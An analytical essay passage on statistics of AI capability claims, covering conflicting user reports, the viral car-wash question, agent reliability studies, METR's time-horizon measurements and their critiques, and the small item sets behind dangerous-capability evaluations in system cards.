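For unrelated reports, the variance components add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate, so the chance of a conflict is 2μ(1 − μ) however the variance is divided. If the testers also used different harnesses and graders, those facets would split the same total into more parts, but the chance would still be 48% as long as the average success rate over all the conditions was 60%. The chance is highest, at 50%, when μ is 50%, and falls to 9.5% when μ is 95% and 2% when μ is 99%.

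A conflict between unrelated reports therefore suggests only that the success rate isn't close to 0% or 100%. If every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the 95% interval for the rate after one success and one failure would be 9% to 91%. With a model like the invented one, five unrelated testers would all report the same result only 9% of the time.

### How little a conflict shows about a new version

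If the two reports have different expected values, the formula gains a term for the gap between them:

P(conflict) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y) + (μ₁ − μ₂)²

Suppose a provider changes the model and its success rate falls from 60% to 50%. Two unrelated reports, one on each version, conflict with probability .24 + .25 + .01 = .50. Two unrelated reports on the original version conflict with probability .48, so a drop that many users would care about raises the conflict rate by only two percentage points.

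The direction of the conflict is slightly more informative. The old version succeeds and the new one fails 30% of the time after such a drop, and 24% of the time if nothing changed. One complaint that "it worked in March and fails in June" is therefore only 1.25 times as likely if the model got worse as if it stayed the same. A single pair of attempts is almost no evidence that a provider changed its model, although providers do change their models, as the documented faults in Claude's servers show.

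A tester would need about 384 unrelated single trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Using the same items and wordings for both versions would cut this to roughly 160, if the drop were about the same on every item.

### At least once, usually or reliably

Some reports conflict only because people mean different things by "can". They may mean that a model succeeds at least once, that it usually succeeds, or that it succeeds reliably. The same success rate can support one of these claims and contradict another.

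| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten attempts | Ten successes in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost never |
| 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| 95% | almost always | 60% |
| 99% | almost always | 90% |

A claim of reliability needs far more evidence than a claim of occasional success. Ten successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 74%. Supporting a rate of at least 99% at the same confidence takes about 300 successes in a row.

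METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. Public arguments about METR's charts are often about this 50% threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls 50% a low bar and points out that there are no data at 95% or 99%.

One of the time-horizon paper's main authors accepts much of this in a post for METR. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can delegate every task under four hours, because some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, almost all free of errors. If 2% were faulty, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

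### Capability and consistency in the Princeton study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) measured how often agents that can do a task do it every time. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available.

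Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. It equals 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), and two runs conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), the measure converts directly into a conflict rate:

P(two runs of a task conflict) = (1 − consistency) / 2

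The invented debugging model's 20% conflict rate corresponds to a consistency of 0.6. Using five runs per task somewhat overstates consistency. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs cannot split evenly.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models, which solved far more tasks at least once than they solved every time. Their overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well agents predict their own success, improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose substantially. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled simulated tool failures well, but paraphrased instructions affected some models much more than others. The study used one harness per benchmark, so other harnesses could give different results.

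Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Part of the explanation may be the measure, because a model that fails every time gets the maximum score. A model that succeeds on 5% of runs can't have a consistency below 0.81, whereas one that succeeds on 50% can score anywhere from 0 to 1. A rise in consistency is therefore an improvement only if accuracy hasn't fallen.

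In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers point out that developers can work on a fixed set of failures but can't easily plan around failures that change from run to run. Unrelated reports don't show which kind of failure an agent has, because at a given success rate the reports conflict equally often with either kind.

### Can a failure show that a model lacks an ability?

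Gwern (2020), who experimented with the early language model GPT-3, argued that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 failed, Gwern nearly always found a prompt and settings that eventually worked, and concluded that the original prompt was at fault. A model that can reach the answer may still fail because of an unlucky run or a poorly worded prompt.

This asymmetry reverses when the claim is that a model can do a task reliably, rather than at least once. A model that succeeds 60% of the time is 40 times as likely to fail a given attempt as one that succeeds 99% of the time, so one failure is strong evidence against 99% reliability. A success is only 1.65 times as likely from the more reliable model, so it does little to support the claim.

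Even when the claim is only that a model can do something at least once, a success is weak evidence if the model could have guessed the answer. The table below compares a model that has an ability, and succeeds on 90% of attempts, with a model that only guesses. Each figure is the first model's chance of success divided by the second's.

| Task | Chance of guessing right | One attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts |
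|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of two answers | 50% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Choice of four answers | 25% | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Short answer | 1% | 90 | 1.6 |
| Working program | 1 in a million | 900,000 | 10,000 |

A single working program is convincing even if it took a hundred attempts. A single correct short answer is good evidence if one tester tried once, but weak evidence if a hundred people tried and one posted a success. Searching for a prompt that works, as Gwern did, also counts as many attempts, and someone who keeps rewriting a prompt may put part of the answer into it.

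### Posted examples are not a random sample

People who post examples choose both what to try and which results to share. In *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion, one participant complains that people like to share good samples but critics like to share bad ones even more.

Suppose fans of the invented debugging model post half of their successes and 5% of their failures, and critics do the reverse. Successes then make up 94% of the fans' posts and 13% of the critics' posts, although both groups use the same model, which succeeds 60% of the time. Even if every post is accurate, a random post from each side will conflict 82% of the time, compared with 48% for two unselected reports.

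Collecting more posts doesn't remove this bias. With 1,000 posts from fans, the standard error is less than one percentage point, but the estimate is 34 points too high. In this example, the biases would happen to cancel out if there were equal numbers of fans and critics. With twice as many critics as fans, successes would make up 46% of all posts. Readers don't know how many fans and critics there are or how selectively they post.

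Viral examples have a different weakness, because everyone repeats the same question in the same words. Thousands of repetitions remove the run variance but leave the item, wording and interaction components, which total .14 for the invented model. The result therefore estimates the model's general success rate at debugging with a standard error of 37 percentage points, which more repetitions would not reduce. Two unrelated trials would have a slightly smaller standard error of 35 points.

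Temperature zero can make a failure look even more conclusive, because the model may repeat the same wrong answer whenever anyone checks. A participant in the GPT-3 discussion says some of the failures people were sharing were of this kind.

Testers can avoid selective posting by reporting everything they ran. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, did this with a set of questions for GPT-3, stating that they were all the examples run with that prompt. Davis also said that the set excluded results from a smaller experiment with another prompt. Readers therefore know that no successes with that prompt were left out of the set, although Davis still chose the questions.

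### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a trick question spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* says that sceptics took such answers as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent.

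Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to each model once and then ten more times, on behalf of Opper, a company that provides access to many models. How many of them "can" answer it depends on the meaning:

| Meaning of "can" | Models, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| At least one correct answer in all eleven runs | 21 |
| Correct on more than half of the ten repeats | 9 |
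| Correct on all ten repeats | 5 |

Eleven models passed the single run, but only five passed the ten-run test, because it set a stricter standard. The overall success rate hardly changed, from 21% to 20%, although Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse" on repetition.

In the published scores, two runs of the same model gave opposite answers 11% of the time, and runs of two different models did so 32% of the time. The choice of model therefore contributed more than chance to disagreement about whether "AI" could answer the question. For some models, though, chance alone could often produce conflicting answers. GPT-5 was right on seven of ten repeats, and at that rate two users would get opposite answers 42% of the time.

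Some correct answers were lucky guesses of the kind that weakens Gwern's argument. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them takes energy. It gave the same argument on all ten repeats but recommended walking each time.

Wunderlich also arranged for 10,000 people to answer the question, and 71.5% chose driving. The post concludes that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average human. But the human figure is a share of people who each answered once, while GPT-5's is a share of one model's runs. It could be that 71.5% of the people would always get the question right and the rest would always get it wrong. GPT-5's true rate is also uncertain, since seven correct answers out of ten give a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 93%.

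Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that failed every repeat, answered correctly every time with a different prompt, although Wunderlich's post describes the correct answer as not "accessible" to such models. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested the model with six prompts, 20 times each. It never succeeded with the bare question, but it succeeded 85% of the time when told to work through the situation, task, action and result, and 100% with a prompt that added a role and details about the user. If two testers each picked one of the six prompts at random, they would disagree 50% of the time, compared with 13% if both used the same prompt. Under Messing's rule, however, the six prompts would not count as wordings of the same question.

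The improvement also depended on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same reasoning instructions gave 100 correct answers out of 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside two longer prompts of the kind commercial products use, they gave 0 out of 20 and 6 out of 20.

Researchers need other items to find out what the question shows about common sense. Li and colleagues wrote 142 everyday questions with a hidden constraint and tested 14 models, which answered 84% correctly on average. The average was 62% on questions where something had to be physically present, as with the car. The viral question therefore exposed a real but unusually severe weakness. Even a small change to the item, such as a different distance, could change the answer. Six of seven open-weight models preferred walking to the car wash at short range and switched to driving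 only when the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

They also checked whether models were right for the wrong reason, using 100 pairs of questions that differed by a small edit. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp removed the constraint and reversed the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the ten models when the constraint applied, answering correctly every time. But on 18% of runs it still acted as if the constraint applied after the edit had removed it. When the models were scored on both versions, Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth and DeepSeek R1 moved up from fifth to second. A tester who used only questions like the viral one would have ranked the models differently.

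The choice of items makes an even larger difference in SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 questions with impossible premises. To build it, Wu, Xue and colleagues (*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, 2026) tried candidate questions on a strong model, kept those it failed, and rewrote natural-sounding ones it passed. Twelve models avoided the trap 28% of the time on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 avoided it 44.5% of the time. Part of the gap from the 84% comes from a harder format, which required models to reject the premise instead of choosing between two actions. Wu and colleagues state that they designed the set to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are in everyday use. When asked about the same facts without the misleading task, models showed most of the knowledge they had failed to apply. The failures are therefore evidence about how the models handle such tasks, but poor evidence that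 they lack the knowledge.

### Naam's critique of METR's charts

Chance plays a much smaller part in a dispute from November 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models on 1 September, the forecast was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out at about 12 minutes.

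Those longer horizons come from extrapolations that use the ECI, an index combining many benchmark scores, rather than from direct measurements by METR, so part of the gap may be a conversion error. Measurement error in METR's data is unlikely to explain the rest. METR's intervals have typically spanned about a factor of two in each direction, though they are wider for recent models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the differences between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. If both errors were in the same direction, they would account for a factor of 4.6, leaving a factor of about 7 between the forecasts and OpenAI's data.

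A difference in tasks could easily produce a gap that large. The post for METR reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. METR's original tasks were mostly self-contained, whereas company research depends on context and often lacks a clear test of success. In generalizability terms, the two sides are estimating universe scores for different sets of tasks, so both estimates could be accurate.

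OpenAI's own statements suggest different limits on the length of research task its AI can complete. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, in the company's November data, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Naam's comparison implies a limit of 12 minutes. The three figures are compatible because they assume different amounts of human help and different success rates.

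Success also depended on the kind of task within the November data. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). If one employee reported the result of one training-run check and another the result of one such coding task, their reports would conflict almost two times in three.

METR has also started to widen its set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published a day before Naam's essay, updates METR's evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored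 philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Naam is right that a horizon measured on self-contained tasks doesn't show how long a real research project a company can hand over to an agent, and METR's author had already warned against that reading. But the measurements could still be correct for the tasks METR used. The internal data have their own selection problem, because employees decide which work to give to agents. Some of that work may also be impossible, an objection Naam lists. If 15% of the tasks at a given length were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which could shorten the measured horizon considerably.

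Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. ErnestScribbler found that METR's estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% under different treatments of the human completion times. This result supports the trend on METR's tasks but can't show whether horizons on company research grow at the same rate. To find out, researchers would have to run successive models on both sets of tasks, with the same amount of human help and the same required success rate.

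## Small item sets in dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause severe harm or seriously help someone cause it. The usual subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Developers publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, concludes "with some uncertainty" that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

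Judgements of this kind can rest on very few items. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the next system card on a biology exercise in which people worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. METR (2026) ran a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on five AI research tasks. METR (2026) explains that its later judgement that Mythos 5.2 is "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks rests mainly on what Anthropic told the evaluators and on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. The last row of the table below shows METR's much larger test of time horizons.

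| Evaluation | Items | Repetition or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biology exercise, Mythos 5.2 | 2 scenarios | 16 participants per scenario |
| AI research, Opus 5.5 | 5 tasks | 10 business days of access |
| AI research, Mythos 5.2 | Mainly 1 task | A questionnaire and an interview with a researcher |
| Time horizon, version 1.1 | 228 tasks, of which 31 take people 8 hours or more | Usually 6 to 8 runs per task |

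When an evaluation has one main task, the item is a hidden facet. Mythos 5.2 may be unusually good at that particular contest, and repeating the contest can't show whether it is. METR reduces this risk by using other kinds of evidence, and refers readers to a later assessment that draws on much more of Anthropic's internal information.

Using several benchmarks also helps. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity evaluations in its card. Items that happen to suit the newer model are a less likely explanation for a lead on nearly every set than for a lead on one.

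### How much information reruns add

Suppose a tester has ten items and runs each ten times. The 100 results are worth fewer than 100 independent trials because runs on the same item tend to agree. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs on the same item, which equals the item variance divided by the sum of the item and run variances. With n items and K runs on each, the effective sample size is

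nK / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

This is the same correction as for related questions, with each item's runs treated as a group. If ρ is 0.5, as in the U-shaped distribution that Wang found on most benchmarks, the 100 runs give about as much information as 18 independent trials.

| Runs on each of 10 items | Total runs | Effective sample size at ρ = .5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 13 |
| 5 | 50 | 17 |
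| 10 | 100 | 18 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 20 |

The limit is n/ρ, so no number of reruns can make these ten items worth more than 20 trials.

On METR's tasks the correlation, ρ, is probably higher. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If success rates in the mixed third were all 50%, ρ would be about .67. If they were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would be about .78. Six runs on one such task therefore give about as much information as single runs on 1.2 to 1.4 tasks. The true correlation may be slightly lower, since a model can succeed six times in a row on a task that it sometimes fails.

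An interval that reflects only variation between reruns leaves out most of this uncertainty. If a model solves half of all attempts on ten items, with ten runs per item and ρ = .5, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points from run noise alone and 11.7 points when the choice of items is included. Wang pointed out that Terminal-Bench's published intervals reflect only reruns. METR's time-horizon intervals account for the choice of tasks as well as the runs.

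### Intervals for ten items

The usual 95% interval for a success rate adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n]

where p̂ is the observed rate. With few items this formula can fail badly. If a model solves 9 of 10 items, the interval runs from 71% to 109%. If it solves all 10, the interval has no width at all, as though ten items had proved that the model never fails.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error that p itself would produce. With z = 1.96, the ends are

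[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior. If the prior makes every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after s successes and f failures the rate follows a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, and the 95% interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian, even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
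| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% | 23% to 77% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 59% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% | 83% to 94% |

The usual interval and the Wilson interval nearly agree at 100 items, but the choice between them matters at ten. If a model's true success rate is 90%, it solves all ten items 35% of the time, and the usual interval then shrinks to a single point at 100% and misses the true rate. Over all possible results on ten items, the usual interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time, compared with 93% for Wilson. At 100 items, the usual interval contains it about 93% of the time.

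None of these formulas by itself accounts for repeated runs of the same item. A tester who runs each of ten items ten times and sees 80 successes in total could enter 100 trials into Wilson's formula and get an interval of 71% to 87%. Entering the effective sample size of 18 instead gives 57% to 92%. Even this interval is too narrow, because the tester has to estimate ρ from the same ten items.

In the biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. The 95% Wilson intervals are 57% to 93% and 64% to 97%. Both assume independent answers, but the card mentions teams, and teammates who shared an experience probably gave similar answers. The intervals also reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of participants. With two scenarios, the estimate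 of the variance between scenarios has one degree of freedom, and its 95% chi-squared interval runs from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it.

Other results from the exercise depend on graders' judgment. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model falls short of the company's higher biological threshold, but doubts that this method would detect in advance the first model to cross it.

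### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's horizon is the best-documented measurement in this field, and METR publishes an interval with it. METR gives each task a length, the time it takes a skilled person, and scores each of the model's attempts as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve to the results. As METR describes in a review of its own modelling choices, the probability of success on a task of length t is

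P = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(ln h − ln t)])

where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and a little over one hour at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model succeeds on 82% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 60% at six hours, 50% at twelve and 40% at twenty-four. The curve is so shallow that an error of 10 percentage points in the success rate on twelve-hour tasks would change the horizon by a factor of two.

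The tasks come from about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks each. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks has four times the weight of a single unrelated task instead of 16 times.

METR calculates the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. The program draws families at random, with replacement, until it has as many as before, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and attempts within each chosen task, in the same way. It refits the curve to this dataset and repeats the procedure many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

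In generalizability theory, this is a nested design, with attempts nested in tasks and tasks in families. All three are random facets, so the interval describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks of the same kind, which is the relevant uncertainty for a general claim about software work.

### Wording and harness

The bootstrap can't capture variance from facets that METR didn't vary. Each task has one set of instructions, so the effect of wording isn't measured. METR chooses a harness for each model using a small development set, then uses that harness for the main test. A time horizon therefore describes a model in a harness that METR found to work well.

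METR did compare two set-ups when it moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, a program from the UK AI Security Institute. METR gives these 50% horizons for the original tasks:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
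| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

The changes go in both directions, as an interaction between model and harness would produce, but run noise contributes too. When METR compared scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 differed significantly between the two set-ups. Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third without a significant change in its scores, which shows how sensitive the fitted horizon is to small differences. On the larger set of tasks that METR adopted next, three models' horizons were almost the same in both set-ups. The harness effect in this comparison is therefore small compared with the intervals, but METR chose both set-ups, and other harnesses might differ more.

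### Wider intervals for stronger models

By early 2026 the best models were succeeding on most of the original tasks. METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table gives its estimates before and after the expansion. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
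|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | New | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | New | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | New | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

The extra tasks made the interval for Opus 4.5 much narrower, with METR's upper limit falling from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. A rough calculation gives a similar gain. Suppose a model solves half of all long tasks, with six runs on each and a ρ of .7. The 95% margin of error in its success rate is 23 percentage points with 14 tasks and 15 with 31. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, those margins correspond to factors of about 5 and 2.9 in the horizon. This calculation uses only long tasks, while METR's fit also uses shorter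 ones. Running the 31 tasks an unlimited number of times would reduce the margin only from 15.2 points to 14.7.

The new suite was then too easy to measure Opus 4.6 precisely, and the interval widened again. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours is an extrapolation to more than twice the length of the longest task. When a model passes most of the long tasks, some bootstrap samples contain very few failures on them, and the fitted horizon in those samples rises sharply. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

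A few tasks can change an estimate substantially. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min, while most models' horizons change by only 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five AI-research tasks. On one of them, the success rate rose from zero for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 does well on optimization problems generally. This looks like an interaction between model and item that affects only a few items but has a large effect because so few tasks are that long.

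The critique *How to game the METR plot* raises the same problem with an older result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it solved nothing in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the whole curve down. A developer who trained a model on the few kinds of task in that range could raise its horizon considerably.

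One of the original study's main authors wrote in January that many people overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026). But a wide interval can still settle some questions. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure of 12 hours literally and looks at the tasks themselves. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. If those 19 are treated as a random sample, the 95% Wilson intervals are 51% to 88% for the share of such tasks it solves at least sometimes and 9% to 43% for the share it solves reliably. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours.

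Two models can be compared more precisely than their separate intervals suggest. METR calculated the intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 separately, and they overlap from 5.3 to 12 hours. But both models were given the same tasks, so a task that is unusually hard for its length lowers both horizons, and much of that error cancels in a paired comparison. METR publishes its data, so a reader could resample the same tasks for both models in each bootstrap round and count how often Opus 4.6 has the longer horizon.

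### Errors in the human times and the curve

The bootstrap treats the task lengths as exact, but METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the lengths of the rest. METR believes that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four.

Errors of this size bias the result as well as making it less precise. Some of the tasks listed as longest are shorter tasks whose lengths were overestimated, so a strong model that solves them gets credit for longer work than it did. METR tried to remove this bias by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This method suggests that correcting for the noise would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.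 A simpler check, capping every task at eight hours, lowers recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

ErnestScribbler found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, but people who failed might have needed much longer. Accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, which could offset much of METR's correction. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widens the intervals by 14%.

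The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very short tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve is flatter. METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and fitted the curve again. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the steeper curve crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Its 80% horizon almost doubled. Across all the reasonable curves METR tried, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Correcting a mistake in METR's fitting method in March 2026 also lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. Most of these changes stay within the published intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

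*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions a more basic assumption, that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the systems' results. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The resulting horizons also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

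GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour, so the models between them crossed the flat region, and some of that growth took little improvement in ability. This explanation doesn't apply to more recent models, whose horizons were already well above 30 minutes.

### Why the trend is firmer than the estimates

METR's critics and defenders mostly agree that the rate of growth is better established than any one horizon, because an error that scales all the human times equally doesn't affect the rate. If every human time were too long by a factor of two, every horizon would be too long by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, this moves all the points up equally and leaves the slope of the line, and so the doubling time, unchanged. As noted in the previous section, ErnestScribbler's variations moved the doubling time by less than 10%.

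Other analyses give similar rates. A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, applies item response theory to the same data. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a separate benchmark of machine-learning problems, and language models estimated how long each problem would take a human.

| Analysis | Doubling time in months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| METR, original suite, models since 2023 | 5.4 | 4.2 to 6.9 |
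| METR, new suite, models since 2023 | 4.3 | 3.5 to 5.3 |
| Bayesian reanalysis of the new suite | 4.3 | 3.7 to 5.1 |
| WeirdML | 4.8 | 3.8 to 5.8 |
| WeirdML, human times recalibrated | 5.7 | 4.4 to 6.8 |

The two WeirdML rows show that the trend is much more stable than the horizons themselves. In the first row, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 38 hours, about three times METR's figure. The benchmark's author then personally estimated how long three tasks would take humans and used those estimates to recalibrate the rest. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that this lowered the horizons by a factor of 3 to 8 but lengthened the doubling time by only about a fifth.

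Errors cancel only if they are the same for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than its figures indicate, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

The effect of task choice doesn't cancel completely either. METR's new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Because the effect differed between models, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR notes that the new figure lies within the old interval, but that the interval applies to a completely fresh set of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, so their results should agree more closely than the interval implies.

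Moderate differences in the growth rate also compound. Over two years, horizons would grow about 48-fold with a doubling time of 4.3 months, but about 18-fold with one of 5.7 months. Growth may also not stay exponential. In the Bayesian reanalysis, four growth curves fit the data since 2023 about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts diverge strongly. METR's earlier comparison, which covered models from 2019 to March 2025, favoured exponential growth over linear or hyperbolic growth. Because it doesn't include later models, it can't establish which curve describes the current ones.

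### The November 2026 tasks

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues addressed the shortage of hard items. Its title states that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and found that performance on automatically checked tasks was still improving exponentially.

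METR also added tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Its staff considered none of the models' designs useful, but the best had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. A score of useful or not useful would have missed most of that improvement.

These tasks widen the universe of generalization beyond self-contained software problems, but they make the grader a much larger source of error, and adding tasks doesn't average out a grader's strictness. If METR's staff also come to expect more as models improve, a real gain could look like a plateau. To guard against this, the same people could grade old and new designs together without knowing which model wrote each one. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

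## Capability thresholds: what a failure to find a capability supports

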